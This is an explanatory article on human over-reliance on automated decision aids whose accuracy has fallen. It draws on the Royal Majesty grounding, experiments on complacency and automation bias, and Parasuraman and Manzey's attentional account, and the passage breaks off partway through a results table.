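# Over-reliance on a decision aid whose accuracy has fallen: the evidence and Parasuraman and Manzey's account of automation bias

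## What is over-reliance on an aid that has become less accurate?

A decision aid is a device or program that alerts a person to something, or recommends a judgement or an action, but leaves the decision to that person. Examples include collision warnings, satellite navigation, software that marks suspicious areas on a medical scan, and chatbots that give advice. People over-rely on an aid when they follow it more than its accuracy warrants. This can happen when an aid works well for months or years, then becomes less accurate because something in its surroundings changes, and its users keep relying on it as much as before. The grounding of a cruise ship in 1995 is a well-documented case.

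### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On the evening of 10 June 1995, the passenger ship Royal Majesty, with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts. Its officers believed they were about 17 miles away, in the shipping lanes to Boston. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), traces the error to an antenna cable.

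The ship had left Bermuda at about noon the day before, just after the navigator tested the equipment and found nothing wrong. About 52 minutes into the voyage, the GPS antenna cable came loose and the receiver lost the satellite signal. The ship's owner had configured the receiver to fall back on dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading. The calculation did not correct for wind or current, and an east-north-easterly wind was steadily pushing the ship off its track.

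The receiver signalled the change by chirping for one second, showing the abbreviations SOL and DR on a small screen, and marking its data as invalid. But it was in the chart room, behind the console where the officers kept watch, and the installer had never connected it to a louder external alarm. The autopilot came from a different manufacturer and did not read the invalid marker, because its designers had expected a failed GPS to send blank or frozen positions. It also calculated its own dead-reckoning position and was set to sound an alarm if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS was also doing dead reckoning from the same compass and speed readings, the two positions matched and the alarm did not sound.

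By the NTSB's count the error went unnoticed for more than 34 hours. The officers had several ways of catching it:

- The letters SOL and DR were on the receiver's screen. The officers knew what they meant, and they read their coordinates off that same screen every hour.
- Loran-C, a radio navigation system that uses stations on land, showed the correct position when the ship grounded. Two officers testified that they compared it with the GPS from time to time. The second officer, who had the last watch, treated it as a backup. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two.
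- Someone had left the depth sounder's alarm at 0 metres, the setting for harbours. At the usual 3 metres it might have gone off as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.
- The second officer had the radar on a 6-mile range. At 12 miles he would have seen Nantucket.

At about 1845 the chief officer picked up a radar target when and where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston lanes. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the right one. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it, and he didn't check further because the GPS and the map display were consistent with his identification. The second officer never saw the next buoy in the lane, but he told the master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". When lookouts reported high red lights to port, and later blue and white water dead ahead, he acknowledged the reports but did nothing.

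The NTSB's statement of probable cause first named the watch officers' "overreliance on the automated features" of the bridge system. It also blamed the cruise line's training, the design of the system and the procedures for using it, and the second officer's failure to act on the cues he had.

### The basic terms

The decision aid in this story is the position on the map display. The bridge system as a whole also steered the ship, but the officers still had to judge whether the position was right and step in if it was not. They had the display to help them make that judgement.

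*Accuracy*, which many sources call reliability, is the share of cases in which the aid is right. Somebody has to decide what counts as right, so suppose it means within 200 metres of the true position. A working receiver on this ship was good to within 100 metres, so nearly every fix would be right. After the cable came loose, the ship drifted 17 miles in about 33 hours, or roughly half a knot. If the drift was steady, the plotted position was more than 200 metres out within a quarter of an hour and every later fix was wrong, so accuracy fell from nearly 100% to nearly zero.

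Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define *trust* as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate it. *Reliance*, which some sources call dependence, is what the person does. It includes acting on the absence of an alert as well as on an aid's advice. For example, the officers apparently assumed the GPS was fine because the position alarm hadn't sounded.

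*Verification* means checking the aid's output against independent information before accepting it, and it is hard to make sure the information is independent. The master required his officers to plot the ship's position by hand every hour, but this did not verify the GPS position because they took the coordinates from the GPS itself. The marks on the paper chart were bound to match the map on the screen. The autopilot's comparison of two positions had the same flaw, because both came from the same instruments.

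*Calibration* is how closely a person's trust in an aid, or their estimate of its accuracy, matches its true accuracy. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds an aid's capabilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them. They say trust has high temporal specificity if it changes with the aid's moment-to-moment capabilities, and low temporal specificity if it reflects only the aid's long-run record. The Royal Majesty's officers had high trust in their system, which had worked well for about three and a half years. Their trust was well calibrated at noon on 9 June but badly calibrated an hour or so later, because the system had become less accurate while their trust stayed high.

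*Over-reliance* is relying on an aid more than its present accuracy, the person's own ability and the effort of checking justify. The word "present" matters most, because a habit that was sensible last month can become over-reliance if the aid's accuracy falls, even though the habit hasn't changed. On this ship, checking took little effort, since the Loran-C receiver was in the chart room, where the officers went every hour to plot. Most cases are less clear-cut, and it is difficult to say where reasonable reliance becomes excessive.

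### Why trust and reliance come apart

Researchers often can't tell from a trust rating how much a person relies on an aid. Lee and See explain why with a model from social psychology, in which beliefs about a thing shape the attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and the operator's confidence in their own skill also affect whether trust leads to reliance.

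People also rely on things they distrust. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, found students who doubted AI systems' competence, in mathematics for example, but used them anyway because they were available: "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". Trust and reliance also differ in scope. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats trust as a broad impression of a system and reliance as something that shows case by case, when a person accepts or rejects a particular piece of advice.

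Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the studies that measured both people's trust in automation and their dependence on it. They found that the average correlation across people was quite low, so those who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. In experiments that varied an aid's reliability, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence.

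*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a newer and less stark result. People's self-reported reliance on an AI system correlated moderately (r = .425) with their tendency to follow its recommendations, which leaves about 82% of the variation in behaviour unexplained. The study also reports negative correlations within its separate explanation conditions. These are hard to reconcile with the pooled figure, so the study is weak evidence that ratings can stand in for behaviour. If an aid gets worse and users report trusting it less, they may still follow it almost as often as before.

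### How accuracy falls

An aid can lose accuracy in several ways, and they differ in how easily a user could notice.

| Kind of change | Plain example |
|---|---|
| Sudden | A cable comes loose and a receiver loses its signal at once. |
| Gradual | The spring in a kitchen scale weakens, and the readings drift a little further each year. |
| Lasting | A sensor breaks and stays broken until somebody repairs it. |
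| Temporary | Tall buildings block a ship's view of the satellites while it is in port. |
| Announced | A car displays a message that snow has covered its camera. |
| Silent | A thermometer starts to read two degrees low and looks the same as ever. |
| General | A clock runs ten minutes slow, at every hour of the day. |
| Confined to some cases | A speech recogniser copes well with most speakers and badly with one accent. |

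Real failures mix these types. On the Royal Majesty, the signal was lost suddenly early in the voyage, but the error in the plotted position started small and grew hour by hour. The failure was technically announced, by a one-second chirp and a few small letters in another room. The NTSB nonetheless called it a "silent" failure, which seems fair because the announcement didn't reach anyone.

The same officers had coped with GPS trouble before. Interference or an obstructed antenna sometimes made the position jump about, which they called "chopping". It lasted a few minutes, usually set off the position alarm and made the radar map lurch across the screen. The officers had learned to switch the autopilot to another mode until it passed, so their reliance could change quickly when a failure was temporary and conspicuous. The failure of June 1995 was lasting and hard to notice. Their experience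 of chopping may have made it even harder to catch, because they had learned to expect obvious signs from a faulty GPS and this one seemed to be working normally.

A drop in accuracy that affects only some cases is also easy to miss, because it has less effect on overall accuracy. If an aid that is right 95% of the time on every kind of case falls to 50% on one kind that makes up a tenth of the total, its overall accuracy falls only to 90.5%. A user who keeps a rough running score would notice little change, although the aid is now wrong half the time on that kind of case. Loran-C had a stable and well-known limitation of this sort, as it was less accurate around Bermuda than along the US coast. An officer who knew that could rely on it less around Bermuda and more along the coast.

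### Rare errors, lasting drops and fluctuation

Writers on over-reliance often run together three situations that ask different things of the user.

A person who follows an aid that stays right 99 times in 100 will eventually follow it when it is wrong. That error can be disastrous, and it may show that the person had stopped checking. But following the aid may still have been a good general policy. Whether it was depends on how much harm a missed error does and how much time and effort checking takes.

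If an aid's accuracy falls from 99% to 70% and stays there, the user should expect about thirty errors in the next hundred cases instead of one. Missing the first error is only weak evidence of over-reliance, because it looks the same as a stable aid's rare error. But a user who still misses the pattern after thirty errors has failed to revise an estimate of the aid's accuracy that the evidence has shown to be wrong.

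An aid whose accuracy fluctuates poses another problem. Suppose it is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 55% of the time in fog, and the two conditions are equally common. Its average accuracy is 75%, and a user whose trust settles at that level will trust it too little on clear days and too much on foggy ones. A way to tell which condition holds would help this user.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five reasoning questions with an AI adviser. For one group, the adviser argued for the correct answer on the first four questions, and participants learned after each that it had been right. On the fifth, it argued for a false answer with some of these participants and still persuaded them at a rate well above chance. Participants had been least sure of themselves on these questions, so it was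 reasonable to defer to an adviser with a perfect record. The result shows how people respond to a first error after a run of correct answers, but not whether they would have kept deferring if the adviser had kept arguing for false ones.

The Royal Majesty case fits the first situation or the second, depending on the period considered. Over three and a half years of service, the loose cable was one rare failure of a dependable system, and the officers missed it. Within the voyage, it caused a lasting drop in accuracy, and the officers plotted about thirty hourly fixes from bad data. For much of that time they were in open ocean, where little besides the Loran-C and the letters on the receiver could have shown them the error. In the last four hours they repeatedly encountered evidence that their plotted position was wrong, but they still did not revise it.

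### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The standard vocabulary for these errors dates from 1997, when the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, an engineer at Honeywell, divided the ways people deal with automation into four categories. *Use* is when operators choose to turn automation on or off. *Misuse* is over-reliance, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect or under-use. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, and leave the operator with whatever the machine does not cover.

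Disuse commonly starts with false alarms, and Parasuraman and Riley point out that designers often don't calculate how many to expect. An alarm might detect 99% of dangerous events and go off wrongly in only 1% of safe periods. If danger arises in one period in 10,000, there will still be about a hundred false alarms for every true one, and people will learn to ignore the alarm or turn it off. On the Royal Majesty, for example, officers set the depth alarm to zero in harbour because it would otherwise have sounded continuously, and on this voyage nobody set it back.

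Over-reliance on an aid that has become less accurate is a form of misuse, even though the user may be relying on the aid in a way that was right for years. Abuse often contributes too. The cruise line bought none of the formal training that the autopilot's manufacturer offered, and the layout of the bridge put the only display that showed the GPS failure out of the watch officer's sight.

The two consequences of misuse that Parasuraman and Riley described both occurred on that bridge. Reading coordinates hour after hour without taking in the letters SOL and DR was a failure of monitoring, which researchers call complacency. Accepting the wrong buoy because it matched the map was a biased decision, which they call automation bias. Researchers first studied the two separately, with different tasks and measures. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey later argued that both can be explained by where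 people direct their attention.

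## What did the first experiments on complacency and automation bias find?

Aviation investigators used the word *complacency* for years before anyone measured it. In the 1970s, the coding manual for NASA's system for pilots' incident reports defined complacency as self-satisfaction that can make a person less vigilant, based on an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". In 1981 Earl Wiener, a psychologist who studied cockpit automation, asked in the title of a conference paper whether the term was useful for air safety. The term explains nothing if investigators call a pilot complacent because he missed something, and then say he missed it because he was complacent. Researchers first had to show that people monitor a machine less well than they can, and to find out when this happens.

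### The engine-monitoring experiments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments in which 40 people used a desktop flight simulator. The technical report *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the first experiment, which involved 24 of those people, in more detail.

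Participants did three tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a moving target in the centre of a window, pumped fuel between tanks to hold the two main ones at a set level, and watched four engine gauges with the help of an automated monitor. Each gauge's pointer normally wavered around the middle of its scale, and a malfunction shifted it off centre. If the monitor detected the malfunction, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. If the monitor missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the shift and press the right key.

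Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions. For one group, the monitor caught 14 of them (about 88%) in every block. For another, it caught 9 (about 56%) in every block. For everyone else, its accuracy alternated between these two levels from one block to the next. The experimenters told all the participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but warned them that the monitor was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

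People whose monitor had constant accuracy detected 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for people whose monitor's accuracy alternated. The two conditions did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they differed clearly after about twenty, and the difference grew over the four half-hour sessions.

Parasuraman and colleagues could rule out several simple explanations for the gap. Both groups had detected malfunctions at similarly high rates during practice, when they did all three tasks by hand, so one group was not just better at detecting them. The people with the alternating monitor did not respond more slowly, and they did not neglect the joystick or fuel tasks to watch the gauges. They also did not get more practice at spotting failures, because their monitor missed two malfunctions in one block and seven in the next, and the average of 4.5 matches the average across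 the two constant groups.

In the second experiment, people had nothing to do except watch the gauges. They caught nearly all of the monitor's failures, whether its accuracy was constant or alternating. So the failures were easy to see for anyone who was looking. People missed them when they had other work to do and the monitor's accuracy was constant.

People whose monitor always caught 88% of malfunctions and people whose monitor always caught 56% did not differ significantly in how many of its failures they detected. There were only about six people in each group, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. If the 33% detection rate holds for both groups, a person with the better monitor adds less than one detection per block, and person and monitor together catch about 92% of malfunctions. With the worse monitor, they catch about 71%, even though the person sees plenty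 of evidence that the monitor is poor.

The researchers had predicted the gap from psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", a mindset that people form when they first encounter a device and that hardens each time they encounter it in the same way. An alternating monitor should keep people from settling into this mindset. The results fit this prediction, but the experiment measured only detections, so other explanations remain possible.

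### Frequent changes and one lasting change

The 82% figure does not settle whether people cope when an aid becomes less accurate. Users of the alternating monitor caught most of its failures even though it got much worse every twenty minutes, but they never had more than ten minutes of good performance to get used to. They could also have done well without noticing any of the changes, by watching the gauges closely throughout. The officers of the Royal Majesty had used a dependable system for years, so their situation was more like that of the constant groups.

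The first experiment did include one lasting change, when the experimenters shut the monitor off for the final 20 minutes of the last session. People who were used to a monitor with constant accuracy then detected more malfunctions than before, but still fewer than people who were used to one whose accuracy alternated. This suggests that people adjust to a drop in accuracy, but that their earlier way of working can limit how well they do afterwards.

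It is unclear how much more we can conclude from this result. A monitor that catches nothing for 20 minutes is easier to notice than one that has gone from catching 88% of malfunctions to catching 70%. The shutdown also left people with 16 malfunctions to find in each block, up from two or seven, and people tend to get better at detecting things that happen more often. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the extra malfunctions rather than from a changed opinion of the monitor.

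### A single failure

Most automation in use fails much less often than the simulated engine monitor did, so Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) made their task more realistic by having the automation fail only once in a session. Many of the people doing other tasks at the same time missed the failure, and they were more likely to miss it if it came late in the session than if it came early.

A driving experiment from 1999 had a similar result. Dick de Waard, a traffic psychologist at the University of Groningen, and three colleagues put 20 people in a simulator of an automated highway, where a computer controlled the car's speed and could keep it as little as a quarter of a second behind the car in front. In one run the system failed, and drivers had to take over to avoid ending up 10 centimetres from another car. Half of them did not respond at all, according to de Waard's lecture slides, *Automatisch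 rijden* ("Automated driving"). The drivers faced this emergency only in the automated car, so there is no comparable figure for manual driving. Some of them may also have seen the gap close and not taken it for a fault, since the system was supposed to drive very close to other cars.

Metzger and Parasuraman, in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), tested experienced air traffic controllers with and without an aid that warned them of conflicts, in which two aircraft were on course to come too close. The setting was a proposed system in which pilots would choose their own heading, altitude and speed. When the aid worked, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload than they did without it. When it missed a conflict, they were less likely to detect that conflict than when they had no aid. Their professional experience evidently didn't protect them. Parasuraman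 and Manzey reached the same conclusion from the wider literature in their later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found complacency in both novices and experts, and simple practice did not eliminate it.

Results like these have led some researchers to propose a *first-failure effect*, in which people handle an aid's first failure worse than its later ones. This is plausible because someone who has never seen an aid fail has little reason to expect a failure and may not know what one looks like, and seeing one failure could fix both problems. But an experiment with only one failure cannot test this, because there is no second failure to compare with the first.

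Where people meet many failures, the evidence is mixed. The constant groups in the engine-monitoring experiment kept missing most failures for 100 minutes. By then the worse monitor had let 70 malfunctions through, which should have been enough to show people that it was unreliable. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) gave people an aid for choosing targets in a simulated military command task. Its wrong advice harmed their decisions more when the aid was 80% accurate than when it was 60% accurate. Both versions were wrong repeatedly, so the harm was not limited to a surprising first error.

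People can learn from a failure only if they find out about it, which may explain some of the disagreement. In the engine simulation, a malfunction that nobody caught corrected itself after ten seconds. The pointer went back to the middle and the light stayed green. Participants who were looking at the fuel tanks at the time could miss dozens of failures and still believe the monitor was working well. Users would probably learn much faster if an aid's first failure caused a crash or even just a loud noise.

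### Omission and commission errors

In all of these experiments, the aid failed by giving no alert or doing nothing. An aid can also fail by giving bad advice. In 1996, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term *automation bias* for the habit of using an aid's output as a shortcut instead of looking for information and weighing it. They expected this habit to cause two kinds of error. In an *omission error*, a person fails to act on a problem because the aid gave no alert. In a *commission error*, a person follows wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it.

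By these definitions, the people who missed gauge malfunctions in Parasuraman's simulator made omission errors. An observer who sees only the missed event can't tell whether to call it complacency or automation bias. Commission errors were new because they involve receiving a message and acting on it.

Mosier and Skitka, with two colleagues, tested airline pilots who were used to computerised displays. In a flight simulator, some automated functions failed without warning, and the pilots missed roughly half of these failures. They also received a false message that an engine was on fire, while the engine's other instruments showed nothing wrong. Almost all of them shut the engine down. Some later remembered seeing other signs of fire that had not been there.

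In this experiment, the researchers held some pilots accountable for their performance and not others, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the researchers had held them accountable, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. No group flew without the automation, so the experiment cannot show how many of the same problems pilots would have missed on their own.

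Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick filled that gap with an experiment, published in 1999, on 80 students, half of whom had an aid. *Automation*, Skitka's final report on the project to NASA, gives the details. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press buttons when their aircraft passed marked points on a map or when a gauge went into its red zone. There were 100 such events over about an hour. The aid announced events and told students what to do. It was right for 88 of the events, stayed silent for six, and gave a wrong instruction for six. Students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always correct, so they could check any instruction by looking at another part of the same screen.

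Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events that it failed to announce. Students without it missed an average of 0.18 (3%) of the same events. This is strong evidence that the aid caused most of the omissions, because both groups had the same events, screen and other tasks.

Students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none. The other group had no instructions to follow, so there is no rate to compare. But the correct answer was on the screen each time, and the students knew which source to believe if the two disagreed.

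Even so, the students did better with the aid. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the events that the aid got right and lost about six on the events that it got wrong. An employer who looked only at the total would correctly conclude that the aid was worth having, but could easily overlook that people were now missing events they would almost never have missed without it.

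These students underestimated the aid. It announced 94% of events, but on average they thought it announced 81%. Their estimate of how often its instructions were right was similarly low. So people can follow most of an aid's bad instructions even when they believe it is wrong nearly one time in five and have a perfect source of information in front of them. It is unclear whether the students with the lowest opinion of the aid made fewer errors, because Skitka's table of correlations and the accompanying text give opposite directions for the relationship.

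In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka compared 48 people working alone with 48 pairs, in which a "co-pilot" helped to watch for events while also doing multiplication problems. Across the whole experiment, participants missed about 31% of the events that the aid failed to announce and followed about 54% of its wrong instructions. The pairs did no better than the individuals on either measure.

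### Mammogram readers

The students could settle any doubt by checking a gauge, but a person reading mammograms, the X-ray images used in breast screening, has no such check. The signs of cancer may be faint, and two experienced readers may disagree about them.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, studied a computer-aided detection tool that marks possible abnormalities on a mammogram. The reader then decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. An earlier British trial with 50 readers had found that the tool made no significant difference to their average accuracy. But the tool could have helped readers on the cases it got right and harmed them on the cases it got wrong, with the two effects cancelling out in the average. The trial included only about 16 cancers that the tool had missed, too few to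 check whether this had happened.

The researchers therefore put together a harder set of 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer. The tool had marked ten of the cancers correctly, put marks only in the wrong place in 11, and put no marks in nine. Twenty readers from the trial went through the set with the tool's output. They recalled 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% when readers used the tool in the trial. To check whether the drop was simply due to harder cases, the researchers had 19 other readers go through the same set without the tool, and they recalled 68% of the cancers.

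Broken down by what the tool had done, the two groups made the right decision this often:

| Type of case | Readers with the tool | Readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, not marked | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, but marked | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, not marked | 94% | 88% |

The largest gap is for cancers that the tool left unmarked. Readers with the tool were also significantly better at clearing healthy women whose mammograms had no marks. Both results make sense if readers took a lack of marks as a sign that nothing was wrong. The tool typically put about two marks on a case, most of them false alarms, so a case with no marks stood out. Alberdi and colleagues could not tell whether readers searched these mammograms less carefully, or saw something suspicious but dismissed it because the tool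 had not marked it. The second possibility would mean that readers were also using the tool to make a diagnosis, although its designers intended it only to help them find suspicious areas.

Six experienced readers looked at the cancers again, knowing where they were, and from their ratings the researchers judged that six of the cancers were undetectable. With those six removed, readers with the tool recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers and readers without it recalled 54%, so a gap of about 20 percentage points remained.

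A more serious weakness is that the researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they thought of the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Twelve of the 20 readers with the tool were radiologists, the most highly qualified kind of reader, compared with six of the 19 without it. This difference makes the result more convincing. The readers without the tool were also somewhat more likely to recall women in general, including healthy ones. That could explain a few points of the 25-point difference on unmarked cancers, but hardly all of it.

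This study also comes closer than most to testing a lasting drop in accuracy. The readers knew the tool from the trial, where it had missed about a third of the cancers. In the new set it missed two thirds, and nobody told them. The researchers tried to disguise the change, for example by keeping the number of correctly marked cancers about the same. Between one in twelve and one in four of the unmarked cases in the trial's sets had been cancers, compared with one in three in the new set, so a blank result was less reassuring than readers may have learned to expect.

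Ten of the 20 readers returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four thought the tool had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five thought its marks had been more useful than in the trial. The sample is small, but it shows that trained professionals can use an aid for a whole session without noticing that it misses twice as many cancers as it used to. The readers had little chance of noticing, since a cancer missed by both tool and reader looks like a healthy case until later tests show otherwise. The researchers pooled each reader's decisions over the session, so their results cannot show whether anyone became more careful towards the end.

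Most of the other experiments tested isolated failures of aids whose overall accuracy stayed the same, rather than a lasting drop in accuracy. A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine after one false message has made a commission error, but the same pilot might well ignore the third or tenth false message. To test whether people adjust like this, researchers need an aid whose accuracy falls and stays low, and they have to keep recording what people do for some time after the change.

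## How did Parasuraman and Manzey explain these errors?

Before 2010, psychologists usually attributed complacency to poor monitoring and automation bias to poor decisions. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey argued that both depend on where people direct their attention. For example, a student might make the bad decision to follow a wrong instruction because they didn't look at the gauge that contradicted it. Parasuraman and Manzey said only that automation bias depends partly on attention, so their account also allows for people who see the contrary evidence and follow the aid anyway.

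### From a tendency to an error

The model begins with *complacency potential*, a person's tendency to be less attentive when working with a particular automated system. Its strength depends on the system (its reliability, its consistency and how much of the work it does), on the person (for instance, their attitude to technology) and on the situation, including the person's other tasks.

The tendency may do little harm to people who have time to spare, such as those in the 1993 experiments who had only the gauges to watch. When other tasks compete for their attention, people look less often at the independent information that would show whether the aid is right, or look at it without really taking it in.

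The person then loses *situation awareness*, which the engineer Mica Endsley divides into perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. A meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Manzey and Li, described in 2021 slides on the US National Academies website, supports this step. Across the studies they combined, people had less situation awareness when automation did more of the work, even while the automation was working well.

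In the last step, the loss of awareness leads to an omission or commission error, but only if the aid fails. While the aid is right, a careless user and a careful one get the same results, and the careless one may get them faster. Nobody can tell the two apart from results alone until the aid fails, so researchers testing the model have to measure users' checking directly.

### Two feedback loops

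Complacency potential also changes with experience. In the model, one feedback loop raises it: when a user skips a check and nothing bad happens, the user becomes a little more willing to skip the next one. Parasuraman and Manzey compare this to "learned carelessness", an idea from research on why people stop taking precautions. Carelessness has consequences less often when the aid is more reliable, so users of the most reliable aids should become the most careless.

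In the other loop, users who experience a failure trust the aid less and check it more. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), expected a single failure to have a much stronger effect than a single success, because earlier research had found that one failure could reduce trust considerably. But a reliable aid succeeds many times for each failure, and a user can go for years without experiencing a failure.

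### A test that records checking

Manzey and his colleagues in Berlin tested these ideas with a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Five subsystems automatically keep the oxygen, pressure, temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide in the cabin within safe limits. Now and then a valve leaks or sticks, or a sensor breaks. An aid then raises an alarm and displays a diagnosis, and the participant has to choose the right repair. Meanwhile the participant must record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears, so checking the aid competes with other work.

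The tank levels, flow rates and graphs that could confirm a diagnosis stay hidden until the participant clicks on them, then appear for ten seconds each. The computer logs every click. The researchers worked out in advance which steps are needed to confirm each diagnosis. Confirming the simplest faults takes two readings, and others take three or four. The most complex take two readings plus two adjustments to the system, to see how it responds. A participant's verification score is the share of these steps completed before ordering the repair.

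This method partly answers an objection by Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who argued that missing a failure does not prove that a person checked too little. Here the researchers had a standard for how much checking was enough and could see whether people met it while the aid was still right.

The participants were engineering students who had spent several hours learning to diagnose faults by themselves, so they knew how to check the aid. The information they needed was one click away, and the researchers had told them that the aid was not perfect and that they should check it.

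### How many people followed a wrong diagnosis

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), analysed data from 23 students who worked with the aid for 100 minutes. The aid diagnosed 11 faults correctly, failed to report two, and misdiagnosed the last. About three quarters of the students followed the wrong diagnosis, and about 80% of those had not opened all the readings needed to expose the error.

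The students who followed the wrong diagnosis had also checked less during the first nine faults, when the aid was right every time. They had opened 49% of the relevant readings on average, compared with 89% for the students who later caught the wrong diagnosis. This is good evidence for the attentional account, because the poor checking came before the error and the researchers measured it separately. It doesn't prove that poor checking caused the error, since students who understood the system less well might have both checked less and been worse at recognising a wrong diagnosis.

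*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reported two further experiments. In the first, 42 students had an aid and 14 worked without one. Everyone diagnosed the first block of faults by hand. Over the next three blocks, the aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then, at the end, a wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 students with the aid followed the wrong diagnosis, but 13 of the 14 without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the fault's difficulty explains few of these errors.

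The second experiment involved 88 students, half of whom received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. All the students received one at the end, and 11 followed it. Reichenbach and colleagues had already described this experiment in their 2010 paper, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

| Experiment | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Had not checked fully | Had opened every reading needed |
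|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 17 of 23 (74%) | About 80% of the 17 | About 20% of the 17 |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 18 of 42 (43%) | 7 people | 11 people |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 11 of 88 (13%) | 6 people | 5 people |

The rates vary a lot even though the experiments used versions of the same simulation, partly because half the students in the last experiment had already seen the aid fail. But among the other 44, only nine (20%) followed the wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues mention a similar figure, 21%, for another experiment from 2008. An extra day of practice may also have helped the students in the last experiment, but nobody varied the amount of practice to find out. These experiments show that a substantial minority of trained and warned people, and sometimes a majority, will follow a wrong diagnosis they could have checked,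 but the results vary too much to give a general rate of automation bias.

### Three routes to the same error

The table also contains evidence against a simple version of the account, in which people make these errors because they skip the check. In the first of the two later experiments, students opened about 93% of the necessary readings while the aid was right. Most of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened everything they needed to reject it, so their error must have had another cause.

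Students who opened the readings but still followed the wrong diagnosis may have seen the contradiction and sided with the aid, which would be a decision bias in the strict sense. Or they may have opened the readings out of habit and not taken in what was there. To help distinguish these explanations, Manzey and colleagues examined how long students spent on each reading. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis slowed down sharply when they reached it, while those who followed it spent no longer per reading than they had when the aid was right. The two groups had not differed in this way earlier in the session.

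This suggests that the second group never noticed a contradiction. Manzey and colleagues compare it to *inattentional blindness*, in which people look straight at something but don't notice it because their attention is elsewhere. But a person who noticed the contradiction and dismissed it at once would not have slowed down much either, so we can't tell from the timing alone which happened.

They therefore designed the second experiment to separate the two possibilities. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the last diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the researchers asked which readings the student had checked and what they had shown. The 11 students who had followed the wrong diagnosis fell into three groups:

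- Six had not opened all the necessary readings.
- Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen.
- One reported the contradictory readings correctly and had followed the aid anyway, without being able to give a clear reason.

Three of the four in the middle group said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid's diagnosis were right, but it had been far below normal. Of the 77 students who caught the wrong diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the necessary readings they had checked.

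The researchers concluded that people make commission errors for three reasons: they don't look at the readings, they look without processing them, or they discount what they have seen. The evidence for the second reason is suggestive, but it rests on four people. A click shows that someone opened a reading, but they may not have looked at it. The students also described the readings after they had accepted the diagnosis, so some may have seen the low flow and then remembered it as normal because that fitted their decision. Eye movements are better evidence that someone looked. Manzey and colleagues cite a flight-simulator study in which pilots looked at the display showing their autopilot's mode and still got the mode wrong.

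Discounting may be more common outside this simulation, because the readings here directly contradicted the wrong diagnosis and the students had learned exactly what each reading meant. A radiologist who sees a faint shadow that the software has not marked could much more reasonably decide that it is nothing.

These sources of the error call for different remedies. Making readings easier to reach could help people who don't look, but it would do little for someone who already routinely checks every reading. The officers of the Royal Majesty were already reading their receiver every hour.

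### How success and failure changed people's checking

The second experiment also tested the feedback loops. The aid gave some students five correct diagnoses before the final wrong one, and gave others 20. Within each of these groups, half had met the early failure and half had not. This made four groups of 22, who followed the final wrong diagnosis this often:

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
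|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 (27%) | 3 of 22 (14%) |
| Failure at the start of the session | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 (9%) |

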